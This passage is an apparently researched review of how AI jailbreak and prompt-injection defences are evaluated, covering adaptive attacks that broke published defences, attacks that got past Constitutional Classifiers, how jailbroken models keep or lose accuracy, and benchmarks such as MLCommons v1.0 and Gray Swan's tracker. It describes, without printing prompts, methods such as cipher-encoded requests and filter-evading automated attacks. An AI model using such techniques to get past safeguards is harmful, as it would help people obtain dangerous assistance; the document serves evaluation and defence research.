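The developers may have fixed these weaknesses before FAR.AI ran its tests, and the institute may have defined "universal" differently. But the institute's testers could search for new weaknesses, whereas FAR.AI used a fixed collection of attacks. A skilled attacker can also search for new weaknesses, so the failure of any fixed collection, whether it dates from 2023 or 2026, can show only that a model resists those attacks and very similar ones.

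## Which conclusions about defences and harm depend on the old tests?

Many papers have concluded that a defence works because nearly all of a fixed collection of published jailbreaks failed against the defended model, but such a test can't show that much. Researchers have also concluded that successful attacks are less useful than their success rates suggest, because jailbreaks seemed to make a model's answers worse. Both conclusions changed when researchers used different tests, though some older findings held up.

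### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had already faced this problem with adversarial examples in image recognition. The standard attack uses gradients to find which changes to an image would most increase the classifier's error, makes those changes, and repeats.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them made the gradients useless, for example by adding randomness. The standard attack failed against these seven, but images that could fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues estimated the gradients in other ways and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

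One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Under its developers' strongest attack, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly. They had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence added a new way of encoding colours to a model that already had some protection. Its reported accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% the model achieved without the encoding.

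The remaining two defences performed about as well as their authors had claimed, though their classifiers were right only 47% and 15% of the time under attack. Both used adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the classifier to label the altered images correctly.

Athalye and colleagues recommended that every defence paper include an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. They also suggested using the best attack for each input instead of the best attack overall, since different attacks may succeed on different inputs.

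Schwinn and colleagues note that many image defences were later broken by standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 language model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the retests found rates above 90% for most of the 12.

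They used known types of attack, but gave them feedback from the defended system and enough computing power to keep improving. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences. The team checked all the successful attacks by hand.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. RPO adds protective text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on examples of attacks. The new attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The requests still came from HarmBench, so better attacks alone were enough to overturn the earlier result.

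The other ten defences target prompt injection. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96%. For seven more defences, the paper compares a standard fixed attack with an adaptive one on the same models. The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the table gives only the adaptive result for that model.

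| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack (%) | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack (%) | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
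| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

GPT-5 Mini passed the fixed test without a defence, so any defence added to it would have passed too, even one that did nothing. The fixed attack was more informative on Gemini, where it succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it. This already suggested that Spotlighting did little there.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no protection. The GPT-5 Mini results don't entirely fit this conclusion, because Spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The attack's results vary a lot between runs, which might explain the difference. The team expects the attack to break GPT-5 Mini too with a larger budget.

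PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

One objection is that these attackers had more information than real ones usually do, including some filters' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual rule in security research that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Secrecy did help MELON somewhat. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

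The study also left out defences that set an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted material, because their design would have made the attacks fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Breaking all 12 of the tested defences therefore doesn't show that every approach fails. However, the omitted defences suit only some tasks.

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models can be stopped from helping someone build a bomb. The team collected 321 published jailbreaks from HarmBench and JailbreakBench and had people judge the models' answers by a strict standard. None of the 321 worked on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo or three Claude 3 models. But another kind of request, which the team found by hand, worked on every one of these models in at least two of ten attempts.

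They also trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse HarmBench attacks. All three resisted the published jailbreaks and PAIR, but the handmade request still worked 10% to 60% of the time. The team's own filter stopped 320 of the 321 published jailbreaks, but an attacker could still use the remaining one, which got through consistently.

### A defence that lasted longer

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have resisted attacks better than most defences. They are filters that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. After more than 1,700 hours, nobody had found one that got answers to all eight as detailed as an unprotected model's. The filters flagged only 0.05%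 of ordinary traffic, so they didn't achieve this by blocking everything.

This is much stronger evidence than a fixed list could provide, but the company was testing its own product, and serious weaknesses were so rare that versions were hard to compare. The team found 13 in 695,000 queries to an older version and two in 226,000 queries to a newer one. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, the newer one would still look at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time.

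Results also depended on who the attackers were. Participants in the paid programme found no way to get full answers to all eight questions past an intermediate version of the filters. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced an attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Over 3,700 hours of earlier human testing had produced only one full success against them.

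Anthropic researchers later ran the attack themselves. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past the deployed filters on three Claude models. The researchers used only 25 prompts, and the deployed filters may have differed from the version that survived the 1,700 hours.

Even a defence that eventually fails can make attacks take much longer. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, though every system they tested was still vulnerable. After someone breaks its filters, a developer can still justifiably claim that they add several hours of expert work, but not that they stop jailbreaks.

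### Older findings that survived

Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded in 2024 that successful attacks exist for attackers who adapt to their target. Later tests with newer models and different requests have repeatedly supported this. The old set-up was good enough to show that such attacks existed, but it couldn't have shown how long they would take to find on a newer system.

Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that automated attacks on language models were still weaker than human ones. Nasr and colleagues found the same later that year. On the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and an automated search, people broke all of them and the search broke 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search had one run. Among participants who tried every scenario, the best broke 75%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking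 suggests that the human advantage may now be shrinking, at least against filters.

### Do jailbreaks damage the answers?

An attacker who gets past a model's defences still needs a correct answer. Souly and colleagues found that many apparently successful jailbreaks produced vague or incoherent answers. Researchers struggle to measure how much worse a jailbroken model's answers are, because few people can grade weapons instructions and an unrestricted version of the same model is rarely available for comparison.

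Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics, then tried to jailbreak them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, so that its existing safety training would make it refuse. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

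$$T = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy of the unrestricted model and $A_J$ is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers.

Across eight attacks, accuracy losses ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The PAIR attack reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.9% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. A simple instruction that cancelled the ban on mathematics caused no loss, so getting past a refusal doesn't in itself make answers worse. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss from any attack was 26%.

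The formula can understate the loss if an attack works mainly on easier questions, because $A_J$ leaves out the questions the model still refuses. This could matter for many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The attack seemed to cause little loss, but it got answers to fewer than 20% of the questions in one biology test.

An attack's success rate didn't reliably predict how much accuracy the model lost, and harder mathematics didn't consistently lead to larger losses. Nikolić and colleagues also found similar losses in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and concluded that greater capability doesn't reduce the loss.

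### Newer models lose less

Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in May 2026. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 encoded the question in a cipher. The team tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

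The table shows the average loss over all five sets, with the middle four figures calculated from the paper's results. It also gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Average loss (%) | GPQA accuracy, no jailbreak (%) | GPQA accuracy, jailbroken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 | 64.6 | 39.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3 | 70.2 | 51.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6 | 74.2 | 56.6 |
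| Opus 4.5 | 11.8 | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 85.9 | 70.9 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7 | 92.4 | 87.3 |

Most of the remaining 7.7% comes from one set of questions about DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four sets was 3.5%.

The study covers only Anthropic's models and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Its authors work for Anthropic, but the result is inconvenient for the company because it removes a reason to think that jailbreaks of its models are less dangerous than they look.

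### Does the loss depend on the model or the attack?

The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different attacks. Nikolić and colleagues told PAIR's rewriting model not to change the question, but if it garbled the question anyway, a stronger target model couldn't recover the missing information. A cipher keeps the whole question, so a model that can decode it may still be able to answer. Zhu and colleagues found that models were more accurate on GPQA when they decoded the question successfully (a correlation of 0.79), and that Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. They didn't test PAIR, so this explanation is a guess.

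The choice of attack seems to matter even more than the choice of model. Going from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking reduced the average loss by about 25 percentage points, whereas the choice of attack on Llama 3.1 70B could make a difference of 91 points. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA at 74.2% without a jailbreak, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The finding that some jailbreaks reduce accuracy far more than others therefore still holds for newer models.

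Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the best of the attacks at evading filters, is also one of the least damaging to model accuracy. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy under this attack. Some complicated ciphers also evaded the filters fairly often, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got through, so the average loss over all 28 is a poor estimate of the accuracy a successful attacker would lose.

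Longer tasks may be harder for jailbroken models. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave biology research tasks to an Opus 4.6 agent without the usual safety training, and nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%. The agent was supposed to keep its work encoded but often lapsed into plain text, which a monitor could have caught. A better-adapted attack might reduce scores less.

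### What a successful jailbreak is worth

Multiple-choice scores can make a damaged model look more useful than it is. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{4a-1}{3}.$$

By this estimate, jailbreaking reduces the share of questions that Haiku 4.5 can answer without guessing from 53% to 19%, a loss of nearly two-thirds. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the share falls from 90% to 83%. The estimate is rough, since a model that can't decode a question may give no answer instead of guessing, but correcting for lucky guesses is useful because a real attacker doesn't have four options to choose from.

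The difference grows when a task has several steps. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers, each with the same chance of being right as a GPQA question, and the attacker can't spot mistakes. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 would get all ten right about

$$0.873^{10} \approx 26\%$$

of the time, and jailbroken Haiku 4.5 less than once in 10,000 tries. Without a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 would manage it 45% of the time, so even a small loss per question can add up.

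An attack that succeeds on 95% of requests to Vicuna may give an attacker less help with a difficult project than one that succeeds on 5% of requests to a frontier model. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. A weak model can still do harm when the task is easy, such as writing a phishing email.

Greater capability doesn't reliably make a model harder to jailbreak either. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that scores on capability tests explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$), and attributes the improvement in safeguards to developers' investment in them. A developer that releases a more capable model without improving its safeguards could make successful jailbreaks more useful without making them much rarer. When developers argue that a model is safe to release,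 Zhu and colleagues advise them not to assume that jailbreaks will make its answers worse unless they have measured the loss for that model, attack and task.

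## What do the maintained evaluations of 2026 do differently?

Most attack papers test their targets once, and nobody updates the results when new models come out. Several organisations now run jailbreak tests as continuing projects. FAR.AI does this with the leaderboard it launched in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. So do the security company Gray Swan, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and MLCommons, an AI industry consortium that develops shared benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has proposed a way to rate the severity of individual jailbreaks.

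Evaluators were already testing many models in the same way before 2026. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 models through five public benchmarks, including HarmBench, because each developer was reporting results on its own narrow selection of tests. This made the models easier to compare, but the requests were still public, so anyone could train on them.

### How the MLCommons benchmark works

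MLCommons publishes its jailbreak benchmark in numbered versions. Version 0.5, from October 2025, compared each model's safety with and without attacks. Version 0.7, from February 2026, sorted single-prompt attacks into 17 mechanisms, and MLCommons (2026) invited researchers to propose well-documented techniques for later releases. Version 1.0, from October 2026, is the first to run the whole process, from choosing models to grading them (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*).

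They chose the target models by ranking the open-weight chat models in one hosting company's catalogue by the previous month's downloads, then taking the most popular from each developer in two size classes. Two of the ten selected models dropped out when the host changed its catalogue, leaving three small models (Gemma 3n E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen2.5 7B) and five large ones (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7).

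A rule like this stops researchers from picking convenient targets, and it brings in new models as they become popular. But downloads also favour models that people already use in their research, such as Qwen2.5 7B from 2024, so some inertia can remain.

The requests came from a public MLCommons set of about 12,000. The team gave these to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two models. From the remaining requests in each of 11 hazard categories, they shortlisted the 75 that the most models had handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 from each shortlist, giving 264 in total.

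Selecting requests by how many models respond unsafely avoids the saturation near 0% that makes AdvBench uninformative, but it also partly determines the results for plain requests. A request at the top of a shortlist had drawn an unsafe response from exactly two of the 12 models, or 17%. The rate of unsafe responses to these requests therefore doesn't measure how often models answer harmful requests in general.

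The team implemented 12 published attacks and tuned each one's settings on about 15 other requests and three models. They later dropped one attack from the results because the judge couldn't handle it properly. Each target model received every request both in plain form and as transformed by the attacks. If all 11 remaining attacks were used on every request, each model received about 3,200 prompts. None of the attacks adapts to the target's replies during the test.

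MLCommons doesn't disclose which attacks it used, the transformed prompts or the code, so that developers can't train their models on them. It gives authorised auditors and researchers controlled access. The plain requests are less well protected because they came from the public set, though MLCommons plans to use a private one in v1.1.

The judge is a group of language models that scores each response on two scales from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. A response that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it counts as unsafe, and so does one that endorses the crime without giving useful details. StrongREJECT, by contrast, is meant to give the second response a low score.

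The main result is the Resilience Gap, the increase in unsafe responses when the attacks are added:

$$\text{RG} = U_{\text{attack}} - U_{\text{plain}},$$

where each $U$ is the percentage of responses that the judge labels unsafe. A model that answers 10% of plain requests unsafely and 30% of attacked ones has a gap of 20 points. An ordinary attack success rate would credit the attacks with the whole 30%.

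### Results and the comparison with v0.5

Across the eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, so their gaps were negative. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. If all eight models count equally, the average gap for the five large ones was about −0.5 points.

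Version 0.5 had reported a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against taking the drop since then as evidence that models became much harder to jailbreak in a year, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. The small models' average of 21 points is close to the old result, and the overall figure is much lower mainly because of the large models. Even a carefully versioned benchmark doesn't show a trend unless somebody runs the same models through both versions.

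The difference between small and large models is also uncertain. Gemma 4 31B is at the 31-billion-parameter boundary between the classes. If MLCommons had counted it as small, its negative gap would have pulled the small models' average below 16 points. The attack settings may also have worked better against small models, because the team picked the settings that worked best on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1. Two of those three models are small, and one of the two was also a target.

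Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may have inflated Qwen2.5 7B's gap. One attack had even used that model to write its prompts. They found the overlap after running the tests, but kept both the model and the attack because they calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

Attacks that used role-play or templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 32.8% for attacks that put the request inside a structured format. The other reported categories, including encodings and small changes to the text, ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to decode the encoded requests, in which case their harmless answers would not be a result of safety training.

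### Why would an attack make a model safer?

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps but say their results can't distinguish between them. The model may not have understood the transformed request, or it may have answered in an obfuscated form that the judge failed to decode. It may also have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of it, even though it would sometimes have answered the plain request.

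A model that recognises jailbreaks has a real defence, although it may also refuse harmless requests in the same format, whereas a model that can't decode a cipher is safe only until its developer releases a more capable version. Applying the same transformations to harmless requests would help to distinguish the two cases, since garbled answers would suggest confusion and refusals would suggest detection. Version 1.0 doesn't include such a test, though the team may add something similar.

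Some of the smaller gaps could also be due to chance. Each model answered only 264 plain requests, so a rate near 11% has a margin of error of almost four points. The gaps should be somewhat more precise because both conditions used the same requests, but GPT-OSS 120B's 3.3-point gap is still weak evidence of any effect.

A negative gap does not prove that a model resists jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had one, yet the public jailbreak in FAR.AI's stress test almost always worked on it.

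### A false-alarm rate that can't be right

MLCommons compared the judge's labels with human labels on 859 responses. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. MLCommons had tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms.

These error rates can't both hold across the benchmark. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, the judge would have labelled 37.9% of the responses under attack unsafe even if all of them had been safe. Any unsafe responses would push the figure higher, because the judge catches 83.6% of those. The reported rate was only 18.65%, which the usual correction for a judge's errors turns into an impossible −42%. Even the most successful category of attacks, at 35.7%, falls below the 37.9% minimum that these error rates imply.

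The judge must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in the validation sample. If it still caught 83.6% of unsafe responses, the possible combinations look like this:

| True share of unsafe responses (%) | False-alarm rate needed to report 18.65% (%) | Share of reported unsafe responses that would be false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 78 |
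| 10 | 11.4 | 55 |
| 15 | 7.2 | 33 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 10 |

The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 22%. Maple and colleagues say not to treat the absolute rates as precise, but they don't reconcile the two figures.

The most likely explanation is that a much larger share of responses were hard to label in the validation sample than in the benchmark. The judge starts by looking for refusals, and clear refusals are easy to label. It flagged only 1.56% of responses to plain requests about violent crime, or three in 192, so it clearly doesn't wrongly flag a third of all safe responses. If it never flagged a clear refusal and flagged 37.9% of other safe responses, those other responses could make up at most 49% of the benchmark's safe responses under attack, but would have to make up all the safe responses in the validation sample.

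The sample was also narrow. Its 859 responses came from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models, and it didn't include two attacks that MLCommons added later. One ambiguous request could have produced dozens of similar mistakes. Maple and colleagues noticed that the human labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person labelling it, so a different set of models could easily have given different error rates.

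The human labels may also be partly responsible. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and mostly agreed on whether each was unsafe (a reliability of 0.88), but agreed much less on legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). A single reviewer labelled the rest, and if that reviewer was too lenient, some of the judge's "false alarms" were correct. MLCommons had also used the same 859 responses to choose the judge, which would normally make its measured error rates too low.

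The sample also doesn't show how much of the Resilience Gap is real, because all of its responses came from attacks, so it can't be used to check how the judge performs on plain requests. If transformed prompts produce stranger answers and the judge wrongly flags more of them, the gap will grow even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

The same problem could affect one of the benchmark's main findings. The rate of unsafe responses to plain requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, but under attack the rates for all 11 categories were between 14.78% and 22.66%. Maple and colleagues conclude that attacks do the most damage where models normally refuse most reliably. That is plausible, but a judge that wrongly flagged, say, one in ten attacked responses as unsafe in every category would also make the categories look more alike.

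MLCommons grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, which it hopes will offset some of the judge's error. But division doesn't remove false alarms. If the reference model is truly unsafe 10% of the time and another model 20%, the second has twice the unsafe rate and should be graded "Fair". A judge that catches 83.6% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would instead produce rates of 17.4% and 24.7%. The ratio would fall to 1.4, and the second model would be graded "Good".

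MLCommons deserves credit for publishing the error rates that reveal this problem. It plans a larger set of human labels and a new judge for v1.1, and it is withholding each model's results for individual hazards until it can report proper margins of error. It also has conflicts of interest to manage. The people listed on the paper include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and Google made two of the eight models tested. The paper mentions only one review of the attack code, by a member organisation.

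### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan covers many more models than MLCommons, including the latest closed ones. By early December 2026, its tracker had reports on 78 models, and Gray Swan had tested 54 of them for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. These tests use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, and the score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical misuse (%) | Biological misuse (%) |
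|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 1.4% on the chemical test and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% can become much larger over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

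Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It gets its attacks from public competitions in its Arena, where people try to break models without knowing which ones they are. Since September 2024, it has run 19 of these competitions and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. Unlike MLCommons, it therefore has a supply of attacks from people who can adapt to a model's replies.

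The newest challenge ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. About three-quarters of the participants never broke a model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were spread evenly over the 26 models, even GPT-6.1 Terra was broken more than 600 times.

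That supply of attacks depends on keeping skilled people interested. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) quotes Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, as saying that the community of about 15,000 would be shrinking without the company's efforts. The work has also become more technical, because many contests now involve agents that browse the web and use tools. Fredrikson coauthored the 2023 GCG paper and helped create AdvBench, and he now runs one of the main alternatives to that benchmark.

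Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it grades. According to Kahn, it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for an October competition. If sponsors can train on the winning attacks, their models may do better on tests built from those attacks than on attacks the models haven't seen.

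The company also appears to be testing its own products. In December, it added results for a "Gray Swan Cygnet" version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to a separate benchmark. The company has an independence policy, and none of this shows that its scores are biased. But its incentives matter more than they would for a public test, because outsiders can't rerun the private items to check the scores.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

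Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with 56 models. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one from Artificial Analysis, which tests whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The firm limited the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is more debatable.

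The index also includes harmless requests on the same subjects. Its score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. This makes it harder for a developer to score well by training a model to refuse everything. Neither the MLCommons gap nor Gray Swan's misuse scores directly address that problem. But if refusals counted twice as much as answers in a weighted average, a model that refused everything would still score 67 out of 100. A single score can also hide whether a model lost points by helping with weapons or by refusing to help with chemistry homework.

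Closed models are tested through their developers' services, with whatever filters those include, while open models are run locally without safety classifiers. This is sensible because a determined attacker could download an open model and leave the filters out. But a gap between a closed model and an open one may come from the filters, so it doesn't show which developer did better safety training.

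Most of the index uses public evaluations, which makes it easier to check but risks contamination. Although the index tests modern models, one component is based on an older request list, *FORTRESS* (2025), a Scale AI benchmark covering weapons, political violence and crime. Scale AI released part of it as a public dataset, so developers may have trained newer models on those requests.

Scale AI is also among the partners that supported the launch. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make models, helped develop the list of risks behind the index. Gray Swan is another partner, and the five "general" risk areas on its tracker match those on the index's list. If the index and the tracker agree that a model is safe, the agreement is useful, but the two are partly based on the same ideas about what to measure.

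### Rating one jailbreak at a time

These evaluations all measure how well models resist a collection of attacks. They don't measure how serious any particular jailbreak is, so a method that produces mild insults can have the same success rate as one that produces working malware.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the rating is based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity framework, developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software.

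Attack success rates are a poor guide to all three criteria. They don't measure how much capability an attacker gains, as the tests of jailbroken models' accuracy showed. An attack that works on only one narrow subject has limited scope even if it never fails there. An attack that needs expert preparation is harder to deploy than a prompt anyone can copy, although both could score 100%.

A rating can't replace a benchmark because it doesn't show how many other jailbreaks exist or how easily someone could find them. Its value also depends on who assigns the scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member firm has published its own framework for managing frontier risks. These firms would be rating failures in their own products and would have an obvious interest in low scores.

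In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers already dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and set their own timelines for fixing them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has direct experience and an interest in giving outside testers more influence. Shared criteria for rating severity would at least make such disputes more specific, and they would help more if someone other than the developer could assign the rating.

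### What each approach gives up

The four approaches make different compromises:

| | MLCommons v1.0 | Gray Swan tracker | Artificial Analysis index | Frontier Model Forum rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Numbered releases; published attacks, some several years old | New models and regular attack competitions | Current models; partly older public tests | Can be applied to each new jailbreak |
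| Secrecy | Public requests, private attacks and judge settings | Private test items | Four of five evaluations are public | A score can be published without the prompt |
| Reproducibility | Full materials only for approved reviewers | Public scores, but outsiders can't rerun the items | Public parts are easier to repeat | Depends on whether different raters agree |
| Main costs | About 3,200 prompts per model, plus human labels | Prizes, staff and testing | Testing 56 models, with open ones run locally | Expert assessment of each jailbreak |
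| Closed systems | None yet | Yes | Yes, through developers' own services | Yes |

Of the three tests, the MLCommons one takes the fewest resources to repeat on a new model because it reuses existing prompts and doesn't adapt the attacks to each target. Without that adaptation, the large models probably look safer than they would against a determined attacker.

MLCommons left out closed models partly because providers could keep the private prompts and partly because the providers' terms may prohibit this kind of testing. Gray Swan's relationships with developers make it easier to arrange tests of closed models, but also create its main conflicts of interest. A fully independent group would have fewer conflicts but might have more trouble getting access.

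Secrecy has a similar drawback, because it protects a test from contamination but also hides mistakes. Anyone can download AdvBench and count the bomb requests, but outsiders learned of the problem with the MLCommons judge only because MLCommons published the judge's error rates alongside its results. If a private benchmark published only a leaderboard, it could have the same problem and no one outside would be able to notice.

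## What would a maintained practice for attack papers require?

A university group writing one attack paper can choose its targets carefully and save its data, but it can't run prize competitions or keep a private test going for years. Somebody else has to replace old requests and keep checking the judge after the paper comes out. The practice proposed here divides the work between each paper's authors and a steward, an organisation that maintains shared test material for many papers.

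Researchers have already tried most parts of this practice separately, often on tests of general ability. Nobody seems to have combined them for jailbreak attacks, so the practice as a whole is a proposal. Its specific numbers are also proposals, except where they come from a named study.

### Matching the target to the claim

| Claim in the paper | Targets it needs |
|---|---|
| How refusal works inside a model | One open-weight model, which can be old |
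| The new attack beats earlier ones | An old model as a fixed anchor, plus several current open-weight models from different developers |
| The attack is a risk now | Current open-weight models, plus a dated test of at least one deployed system |

The anchor gives later teams a target that will never change. The test of a deployed system will go out of date, so the paper should record the exact model name, the interface, the dates and the settings. It should also record whether a filter or the model stopped each failed attempt, if the provider's error messages show this. A group that can't afford to test a deployed system can still publish, but it should leave claims about present risk out of the abstract.

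### What each paper should report

Every paper needs a baseline in which the team sends the requests without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting it twice, once with a single attempt and once with as many attempts as the attack gets.

Luo and Han show why the second version matters. Against Vicuna, four attacks that use a language model to write prompts succeeded on 70% to 91% of requests, compared with 98% for plain requests with the same budget. The attacks clearly helped against Llama 2, where they succeeded on 34% to 81% of requests, compared with 9% for plain requests.

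Every attack should get the same response budget. In Luo and Han's tests, an attack with more prompt variants got fewer repeats of each. A paper could also report success after 1, 5 and 25 responses, which would show whether an attack works quickly or only after many attempts. It should count calls to other models separately.

Authors should save every response, including failures, so that others can rescore them. With 200 requests, 25 responses per request and five targets, an attack produces at most 25,000 responses, or roughly 50 megabytes of text. Some will contain harmful material, so the steward could hold the responses and give access to researchers who apply.

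Nguyen and colleagues also advise computing the final score with a different judge from the one that guided the attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest reporting results from at least two popular judges, since judging takes little compute compared with running attacks. When they compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT classifiers on 5.3 million responses, the gap between the two reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

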